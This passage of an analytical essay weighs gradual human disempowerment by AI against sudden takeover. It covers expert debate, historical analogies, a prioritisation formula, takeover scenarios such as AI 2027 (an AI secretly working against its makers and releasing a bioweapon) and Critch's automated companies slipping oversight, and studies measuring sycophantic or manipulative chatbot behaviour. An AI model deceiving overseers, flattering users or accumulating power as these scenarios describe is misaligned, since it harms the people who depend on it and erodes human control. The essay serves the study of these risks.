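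Another participant in these discussions objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, so the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a takeover. Later monarchs gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused.

David Krueger, also one of the paper's authors, suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Once some leaders took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson thought this scenario required misaligned AI, since a leader could otherwise hand power to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed, because the leader would be getting what he had asked for.

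For Duvenaud, the deciding question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several countries in an arms race, each with an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit their countries to threats that nobody could withdraw. A country with a weaker diplomat might reject a complicated agreement for fear that it would lose power later. He isn't certain which outcome is more likely.

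Most people might also lack access to good advice. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a government probably wouldn't let its citizens have AI that could organise really effective protests against it. Officials could then have AI that followed any instruction, while everyone else had a restricted version.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves. If the word also required protecting humanity from every bad outcome, then by definition aligned AI could not disempower people, and the guess that this is ten times less likely would contain no information about the world.

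The estimate also depends on who has to lose influence for an outcome to count as slow disempowerment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that everyone loses it and a 20% chance that a small elite ends up with nearly all the power, half from coups and half from a slow process in which workers stop mattering. The probability of slow disempowerment is 2% if it has to include everyone, but 12% if it only has to include ordinary people. People who have lost all their influence may not care much whether a few billionaires have kept theirs. Davidson agrees that power could become concentrated through this slow process, without anyone plotting to seize it.

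Another commentator grouped gradual disempowerment with extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and gave the group a probability of about 40%. He put the chance of a takeover by scheming AI at about 10%. His ranking is the reverse of Davidson's largely because he grouped the risks differently. Both sets of numbers are guesses and don't justify ignoring either kind of risk.

Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI that isn't trying to seize power but isn't quite working for its users either. People prefer AI that flatters them, and companies that tell customers the truth lose business. To compete, everyone has to use AI that diverts more and more resources to its own ends. He found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because AI that is truthful wherever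 people can check it may be truthful elsewhere too.

### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson gave another reason to put sudden risks first. By the time a takeover is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and the AI or the people behind it will be fighting back. A slow problem becomes visible as it develops, so he suggested leaving most of the work on it until later, when people would understand it better and have more capable AI to help.

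People who predict disasters may also underestimate how hard others will try to prevent them. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert called this "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for example, expected ruling classes to do too little to avert revolution. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits, but programmers fixed most of the important systems in time.

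Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people often confuse predictions with warnings. "Half of these jobs will disappear" could be a prediction of the most likely outcome or a warning about what will happen unless someone acts, and a warning that works looks like a bad prediction.

He considered this only one reason to be somewhat less worried, and thought it would be dangerous to cut back work on existential risks because of it. A list of avoided disasters is weak evidence on its own, since one could also list fisheries that collapsed and wars that people foresaw but did not prevent. One would need a representative sample of old warnings to find out how often people responded in time.

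Schubert later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they can't see it in time or can't act once they do. Both conditions fit undramatic risks fairly well. Millions of people knew about the Y2K problem in advance, and they knew the exact date by which they had to fix it. There is no such deadline when a benefits agency's staff gradually forget how its rules work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, which supports the same conclusion. He says that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, although new machines have often provoked revolt. English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s.

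People threatened by AI may be better at organising than those workers were, since many are highly skilled professionals. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union might cushion job losses while China keeps tight control of both AI and public debate, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely.

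He argues that fear of advanced AI could change society before the technology arrives. If enough people expect to lose control, they may force governments to restrict AI, which would prevent the loss of control they expected. The political conflict would also produce memorable strikes, riots and elections, so the risk would become dramatic.

But resistance doesn't always succeed. The British government sent soldiers against the textile workers and made breaking machines punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Duvenaud expects people to oppose AI too, but thinks they will mostly fail. He expects politicians to promise to keep people in charge, then find that their country can't risk falling behind. He thinks governments would restrict people's freedom to protest if 30% or 40% of them had no job and plenty of time to do it. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, the mistake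 of judging a danger only by the societies that survived it. He accepts that people could lose control permanently even while living peacefully with AI.

Waiting also works only if people can still correct the problem when they notice it. A gang that bribes police officers and frightens witnesses makes a city less able to fight gangs, so the city may become unable to recover years before the gang is at its most powerful. Similarly, a government could become unable to recover while its services were still improving, because it had lost the people who knew how to run them.

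Several safeguards could fail for the same reason. If the economy, the state and culture each had a 20% chance of no longer protecting people's influence, and those chances were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be less than 1% (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three depend on society needing human work, the loss of that need could make them fail together, and the chance of this could be as high as 20%. A benefits agency that has lost its caseworkers can borrow some from another agency, but not if every agency replaced its caseworkers with AI in the same decade.

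### The ozone layer and antibiotics

People have corrected some slow problems much better than others. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had settled the cause. Countries have since stopped making nearly all the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

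Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use could breed resistant bacteria. Doctors and farmers still overused antibiotics for decades. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2022 that resistant infections had directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Some countries have cut unnecessary use, but the problem is far from solved.

Experts gave early warnings about both ozone depletion and antibiotic resistance, so a lack of warning can't explain the difference. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could switch to selling substitutes. Antibiotics have millions of prescribers and no general substitute, and each patient may benefit from a drug even if its overuse harms everyone. The ozone layer also repairs itself once the chemicals are gone, whereas resistant bacteria can persist after people use fewer antibiotics.

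Vividness may also have mattered. Satellite maps of the "ozone hole" gave people something to picture, while a death from a resistant infection often looks like any other hospital death. Ozone depletion is therefore not a clear example of an undramatic problem that people fixed.

AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies build the most advanced models, so governments know whom to regulate. But its use is more like that of antibiotics, because millions of organisations decide separately how much work to give it, most of them benefit, and going back to human workers would be expensive. Regulating developers would probably be easier before those organisations depend on their products, which is a reason to start some of the work early, even if most of it can wait.

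### Whether losing control would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, replied to Kulveit and colleagues' paper by asking whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. The English aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He also argued that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, it would be arbitrary to put human welfare first at any cost.

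Duvenaud uses the aristocracy as a warning instead. Aristocrats owned the land and had influential connections, but they mostly missed out on industrial wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer. Even if he is right, their loss was small compared with what everyone else gained. Barnett's comparison is weaker on another point. Industrialists still needed laws that protected people, including aristocrats, but an economy run by AI might need such laws less.

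Critics asked Barnett what people could offer AI systems that did everything better. He answered that people could trade their land and investments, much as retired people live on savings. The law already protects each of us from the rest of society, which could easily overpower us. His critics doubted that human laws could bind far more intelligent machines, and pointed out that chimpanzees couldn't have used a legal agreement to keep people out of their forests. They also warned that if AI systems earned higher returns than people, the systems would end up owning almost everything.

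In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers everything from living very well on less than 1% of the world's income to much worse futures. This is a fair objection to any estimate that gives one probability for all of them, because a foundation should care much more about preventing hunger than about preventing a future where people live comfortably but have little influence.

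Davidson, too, thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good. People are often selfish and badly informed, so he thinks it might be a mistake to withhold control from AI that would use it better. Duvenaud accepts that AI may eventually make most decisions in a good future, provided people would approve if it asked them. He objects to a future that results from competition and that nobody wants. He suggests that anyone who doesn't mind who runs the earth in a thousand years imagine the day when their own descendants starve or get replaced.

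Estimates of the chance of "doom" depend heavily on one's values. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of doom by 2100, meaning the loss of almost everything he values, at 70–80%. If he were happy with a future full of competing artificial beings, he would put it at 5–10%. He expects much the same events in both cases, so most of the difference comes from what he counts as a loss.

Barnett's argument applies only to a peaceful and lawful change. It doesn't justify a slow process that leaves people poor, or one they would have stopped if they had understood it. It also has little bearing on the erosion of oversight, since even someone who wants to hand power to AI should first want to check that the AI will use it well.

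### Whether a sudden catastrophe would come first

If a takeover kills everyone in 2035, nobody will benefit from research on protecting democracy in 2060. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that AI could go wrong in other ways "earlier, faster and more dramatically". He still considers gradual disempowerment a major problem, because it could ruin the world even if humanity survived all the other dangers.

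An earlier catastrophe would waste work on slow risks, so the possibility of one lowers the work's expected value, but often not by much. A 20% chance of such a catastrophe lowers it by a fifth. The chance would have to be 90% to reduce it to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

Sudden risks could also deserve priority if they arrive sooner. If takeover is a danger in five years and the slow process would take thirty, people who survive the first would have another 25 years to work on the second. But some preparation can't wait that long. For example, researchers in 2050 won't be able to measure how well people checked AI's work in 2026.

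Slow risks may also lead to sudden ones. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and ends with a faster takeover. Someone who announces on the radio today that he is the new president has to persuade soldiers and officials, who can phone one another to check, but someone who controlled an army of robots wouldn't have to persuade any soldiers. A country that had slowly replaced its soldiers with robots would therefore be easier to take over in a day, and keeping some human soldiers could reduce both the slow and the sudden risk.

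### What one more researcher could achieve

A foundation can combine likelihood, severity, difficulty and existing effort in a simple formula:

value of one more researcher ∝ (probability × severity × ease of reducing the risk) / number of researchers already working on it

The formula divides by the number of researchers to account for diminishing returns. It assumes that adding 1% to the staff always removes the same share of a risk, so one more person makes less difference in a larger field.

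Suppose that AI takeover and slow disempowerment would be equally bad. Takeover has a 10% chance and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while slow disempowerment has a 1% chance and 20 people. The slow risk is a tenth as likely but gets only a fiftieth of the effort. These numbers are invented, since nobody has a good count of how many people work on each risk.

| | Takeover | Slow risk, equally hard to reduce | Slow risk, ten times harder to reduce |
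|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Current researchers | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the risk that 1% more staff removes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fall in probability per extra researcher, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

If the risks are equally hard to reduce, an extra researcher achieves five times as much on the slow one (1/10 × 50 = 5). If the slow risk is five times harder to reduce, she achieves the same amount on either, and if it is ten times harder, she achieves half as much on the slow one.

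Even the result that favours slow risks doesn't justify splitting researchers equally. The advantage shrinks as people join, and it disappears once 100 people work on the slow risk, a tenth of the number working on takeover. If the slow risk is ten times harder to reduce, the right number is ten, so the current 20 would already be too many. One participant in the online debate similarly suggested that 1% to 10% of people in AI safety should work on gradual disempowerment. He reasoned that such a small community should concentrate on dangers that the rest of the world won't be able to work on once they appear.

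How hard a risk is to reduce therefore matters as much as how likely it is, and is even harder to estimate. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the slow problem is even more underinvested in than takeover, but is "way harder to make progress on". Elsewhere Duvenaud calls it "much less shovel-ready" and says that work on preventing sudden betrayal by AI still needs more money. A field with 20 people may look harder than it is, because few have tried to find its easier problems. A foundation could pay for a few small projects to test this before deciding whether to fund a hundred people.

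The formula is least reliable for a tiny field. It implies that the first researcher is almost infinitely valuable, but she may achieve little until she has colleagues, data and a clear question. Existing effort is also hard to count. Duvenaud points out that hardly anyone opposes better institutions, and many people outside AI safety already work on improving them.

The other undramatic risks need separate calculations. Epistemic degradation is probably more likely than complete disempowerment but less severe, and schools and universities already study parts of it. Work on the erosion of oversight may be a better use of resources than work on either. An organisation can plant known errors in an AI system's output and count how many its reviewers catch. This test is inexpensive and produces results within weeks. Reviewers who catch more errors would also be more likely to notice an AI preparing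 a takeover.

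## Making slow risks concrete through scenarios

Gradual disempowerment is hard to study partly because someone who disagrees that people could lose influence over the state can't easily point to the mistake. A scenario gives critics something definite to dispute, because it tells a story about how the future might go, with actors, dates and steps. The ten years in the benefits agency are a small example. A critic could say that the union would have stopped the agency from cutting its staff in year four.

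Dates let people check a story against events. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a dated story in which AI takes over the world. The group complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and wanted readers to be able to judge years later who had been right. In the story, AI can double the pace of a leading company's research on algorithms by January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about double, but METR's range was wide enough to fit a much slower story too.

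### Two slow stories and a takeover

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another too fast for banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

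Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies. The ending stays the same because competition drives events in every version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will probably get there whoever walks in front. The variations help readers see which details he considers unimportant, but they don't show that the ending is likely, since he wrote all three.

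The story has no dates, but people could still challenge its steps. Critics asked why AI managers that served their shareholders would stop benefiting those shareholders. Critch replied that boards would tell their AI to consult them less often, because consultation was slow and their rivals had given it up. The disagreement then narrowed to whether companies could agree to slow down together.

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) uses real companies and dates to describe a scenario in which developers learn to control AI's goals in time, but most people lose their influence anyway. By 2030 OpenAI has dismissed almost all its staff. In 2033 the United States passes a law that helps people borrow money to buy robots and sell the robots' work locally. These borrowers count as small-business owners, though they do very little, and a few families gain control of the local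 licences. By 2040 government spending on people resembles foreign aid, which has moral support but always faces pressure for cuts. The people who own the economy on paper no longer understand it, but their wealth keeps growing, so they have no reason to stop it.

One reader doubted that AI could, as in the story, unify the two main theories of physics without experiments far beyond today's technology. Another calculated that factories doubling every year could cover Mars in about 25 years, roughly matching the story, but expected AI to design much faster ones. Neither objection has much to do with why governments would stop caring about their citizens. More usefully, a third reader noted that the Chinese Communist Party in the story commits to preserving at least a billion Han Chinese people, and suggested that countries adopt guarantees for economically unproductive citizens now, while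 these are easier to obtain.

*AI 2027* has a more conventional plot. Chinese spies steal an AI model from a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI then improves itself until, within about a year, it far surpasses people at every mental task. An employee leaks evidence that the AI is working against its makers, and a committee votes on whether to continue. If the committee votes to continue, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down and people survive.

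Stories about slow change mostly lack single scenes like the theft, the leak and the vote. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he considers slower change plausible too. But he finds it harder to analyse in some cases, and less pressing because people could deal with it later. If other scenario writers think the same way, there will be fewer stories about slow risks, however large those risks are.

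### A slow change squeezed into two years

In February 2026, a scenario about job loss attracted attention on Wall Street. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have stopped spending, and businesses have lost their customers. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%, according to Fortune (2026).

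The scenario gave figures and a date, so Citadel Securities, a trading firm, was able to reply with current economic data. Linas objected in a newsletter piece, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, that the scenario would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has.

The crash in the story also depends on this speed. If the same number of people lost their jobs over twenty years, share prices might never fall 38%, and there would be little to report in the memo. A writer who wants readers to notice a slow change is tempted to speed it up, but readers may then prepare for a crash and overlook the same change happening slowly.

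### A diagram without a plot

A pathway diagram breaks a risk into steps, without characters or scenes. Each diagram in Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* starts with a hazard, followed by an event and its consequence.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI with superintelligent capabilities | AI that is capable at many tasks |
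| Event | AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |

The full diagram for the gradual risk runs from capable AI to its widespread use, then to people losing their jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. Each arrow is a claim that someone can dispute. For example, the last claim would be false if the government paid everyone an income. People could still lose their influence, but the diagram would need another branch to show how.

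The diagram can also help identify where to intervene. Chin argues that the sudden risk mainly calls for early action, such as halting development of a dangerous model. Early action is difficult for the gradual risk because people want AI that is good at many tasks. Most of the work would have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people.

Even this format favours sudden harm, because it has a box for an event, and losing jobs to AI over thirty years is hardly an event. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion, and recovered in less than half an hour. He chose it because the automated trading behind it had spread over years. But the crash gives readers a sudden event to remember, and the recovery makes it a poor example of permanent loss.

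### Why added detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story can make the story seem more likely, even though it can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union were then to break off relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break.

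The second event can't be more likely than the first, because any future with both an invasion and a break includes a break. But each forecaster saw only one version, so mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause the first had overlooked. A scenario could similarly correct an estimate that was too low. The experiment shows that the two estimates are inconsistent, but not which is further from the truth.

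Carroll found in 1978 that just imagining an election result shifted students' forecasts, and that imagining how a college football team's season would go had a similar effect. But a scenario about a slow AI risk might make the risk seem less likely if readers struggle to picture it, as happened when people tried to imagine a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms.

Detailed scenarios can lead specialists to overestimate probabilities too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed stories about the futures of Canada and Japan, including ways Quebec might leave Canada. Only one of the possible outcomes could happen, so the experts' probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercises they added up to more. Open-minded experts, who usually made better forecasts, were especially prone to this, apparently because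 they could see how each story might come true.

Suppose a panel reads three convincing stories and gives takeover a probability of 50%, slow disempowerment 40%, and a future with neither 60%. These add up to 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 33%, 27% and 40%. The numbers are now consistent but could still be wrong, because one story may have swayed the panel more than the others.

### Five likely steps

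Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is a useful check on how convincing the story feels. Suppose each step in the benefits agency story has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| AI drafts the decision letters | 80% |
| AI recommends decisions | 64% |
| The agency stops replacing caseworkers | 51% |
| AI designs the rules | 41% |
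| No later government takes the work back | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of coming true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A reader who finds each step convincing might guess 80%.

A sceptic can wrongly make a scenario look almost impossible by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Earlier steps may make later ones more likely. For example, an agency that lets AI recommend decisions has less reason to hire caseworkers. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the four later steps has a 95% chance once the steps before it have happened, the whole scenario has a 65% chance.

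The 33% is also only the chance of this particular story. If the agency had a 20% chance of losing control in some other way when this story did not happen, its total chance of losing control would be 46% (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2). Critch's three versions raise this possibility, but nobody has assigned probabilities to them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss their own takeover story in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because real events would include strange details that readers wouldn't believe. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, because they could show that most routes end in disaster. But if people who expect disaster wrote all hundred stories, readers would learn that many routes lead to disaster without learning how many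 avoid it.

### An evening at Harvard

Soares's case has raised at least one audience's estimates of the risk from AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unhindered. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

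The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was only one step on the answer scale, because people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 kept the same answer, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

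The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure or of answering the same question twice. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from the comparison. Those included were already unusually worried. Kestin and Soares didn't survey them again, so the effect may have faded within days.

The event also didn't test scenarios, because it consisted mostly of argument and discussion. Its survey question didn't distinguish a slow loss of influence from a takeover. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a plain argument about slow disempowerment, the same argument with a scenario, or a talk on another subject. Researchers could ask about slow and sudden risks separately, then repeat the questions a month later. They would learn whether scenarios change people's estimates, but not whether the new estimates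 are more accurate.

### Whether the safeguards work

Writers can describe several outcomes so that readers don't fix on one. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, varying how fast AI advances and how many organisations control it. *AI 2027* also has two endings, but both follow the same rapid progress in 2027, so it offers no alternative for readers who doubt that AI will advance that fast. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than he had hoped. Tetlock's results also suggest that people who read several scenarios may overestimate the probability of each, unless someone makes them check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

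A fair scenario should also include resistance and recovery. In Critch's third version, people ask officials to shut the companies down, but governments find they can't do this without a civil war. In Laine's story, India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and AI. Linas complains that in the Citrini scenario every force that might slow the crisis fails at once. Writers could ask a critic to write the resistance, since they may not try very hard to make their own plot fail.

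Choosing the most likely event at each point doesn't solve this problem. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84% (1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84). A story about ten quiet years in a benefits agency may therefore be unrealistic because it leaves out surprises, such as a strike or a scandal that brings the caseworkers back.

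A scenario could also describe a successful recovery. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the AI Futures Project's newer *AI 2040: Plan A* as a proposal for what should happen, not a prediction. It includes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. A similar story about slow risks might follow a country that kept enough trained officials to take work back from AI, and show what it gave up to do so.

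Stating a probability for every step shows readers how uncertain the writer is. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI develops in *AI 2027*, which a reader absorbed in the plot would be unlikely to guess. The wording of the question also affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because the first group includes the second. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only about a quarter made this mistake. Writers could therefore ask in how many of 100 possible futures a step would happen.

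Labels seem to be a weaker protection. The opening of the Citrini essay, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". IBM's shares still fell nearly 13%, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested "a self-published work of fiction" had partly caused that week's market dip. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, whose listeners had also been told it was a drama. Historians now think newspapers exaggerated that panic. Investors may also have understood the essay was fiction and sold because it described a danger they had overlooked.

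The title of *AI 2027* caused a similar problem. Many readers treated 2027 as a firm prediction, although Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, had explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it described a faster future than most of the team expected. In November 2025 the team added a note to correct these readers. A label may work better if it identifies the uncertain part, such as the year, instead of calling the whole story a scenario.

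### When one tragedy stands for a diffuse harm

A campaigner who wants a real example may choose the worst case she can find. The death of the 14-year-old who used a companion chatbot is memorable and deserves attention in its own right, but it is a poor example of epistemic degradation. Even if a company responded by detecting every conversation about suicide, millions of students would still learn slightly less because chatbots did their homework.

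Robodebt would be a misleading example of how oversight erodes, for a similar reason. An official thinking of it would look for complaints and obvious errors, and would find few in the benefits agency.

A more representative example would be a student chosen at random from those whose results were close to the average. The researcher could describe what that student could no longer do without a chatbot. Readers might find the story dull, but it would give them a better idea of what most students had lost. The researcher should also report the results for the whole group, because one student's story can't show how common the harm is, even if the student is typical.

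## Measuring slow change with indicators and forecasting questions

A typical student's story can help readers understand a slow harm, but only repeated measurement can show whether the harm is growing. For example, auditors at a benefits agency might repeatedly plant errors in case files and count how many the caseworkers catch.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Share of planted errors that caseworkers correct before the letter goes out |
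| Starting value | 80% in 2027 |
| Regular measurement | Every year, with the same method |
| Stated link to the harm | Caseworkers who miss planted errors probably miss real ones too |
| Threshold for action, chosen beforehand | Below 70%, the agency stops automating and retrains its staff |

Comparing later values with the starting value guards against shifting baselines. If the share fell by three points a year, no single year's drop would look alarming, but after four years the agency would be below its threshold.

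The agency should choose the threshold before it sees any results, because people can usually find reasons to accept a bad figure. NASA's managers justified new O-ring damage by comparing it with damage they had already accepted.

An indicator's link to the harm is often its weakest part, as with labour's share of income. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

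### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, is one of the largest attempts so far. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

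The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this problem.

Those figures count conversations that could do harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

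The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard, because a grader who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. If people started writing more code with Claude, the overall rate would fall even if its advice on relationships got worse.

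The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subject matter can't fully explain the increase. But more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

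Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to warn it of this problem could see its scores improve as the problem grew.

The study covers only a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. It examines conversations one at a time, so it can't follow a person who gradually stops making decisions over a year. It doesn't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need them to understand the world or act on their values. If a company handed all its programming to Claude, the study's filter would discard most of the evidence.

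Anthropic could turn the study into an indicator by repeating it every December with the same instructions and the same grading model. It will eventually want a better grader, which might be stricter. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, it may not be able to regrade those from 2025. It could instead have the old and new graders rate the same new conversations for a year to see how much of any change comes from the grader.

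### Testing whether models support human agency

A benchmark gives every model the same test, so changes in who uses a model don't affect its score. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models supported human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future. An AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. Another model scored each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

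| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement the user has made | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave it to the user whether to quit a job | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
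| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models also did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, an important difference that a single total would hide.

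When 468 people rated some of the replies, they often disagreed about what supports agency, and the AI grader matched their average better than individual raters did. The benchmark uses a fixed definition, but many users would have chosen a different one.

Each test consists of one message and one reply, so the benchmark can't detect dependence that develops over months. The link between its scores and harm is also partly assumed. A model loses points for giving a student the answer, yet in one trial, American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from hints. A developer could therefore raise a model's score while making it teach students less. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials to find out how the tested behaviours affect people, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

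### Why AI use is a poor measure of lost influence

Counting how often people use AI is much easier than measuring how much influence they have left. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's influence over important parts of society. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. An engineer who has AI write all her code may be building things she couldn't have built alone, or may no longer understand her own product. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and testing whether they can predict what a system will do.

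Measures of epistemic degradation have the same problem. One estimate is that 24% of web pages contain AI text. Researchers could repeat that estimate every year, but it wouldn't measure whether those pages had become less accurate.

Combining many figures into one index can make slow change harder to measure. Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) puts AI's takeover at 40.5 out of 100 and projects that human control will end in December 2031. The index rose by 0.8 points in October. Its gauges for what AI does on its own and for money and computing power also rose, but its gauge for how much people lean on AI fell slightly, from 24.9 to 24.8. An average of such different things can't show when people will lose control, let alone the exact month.

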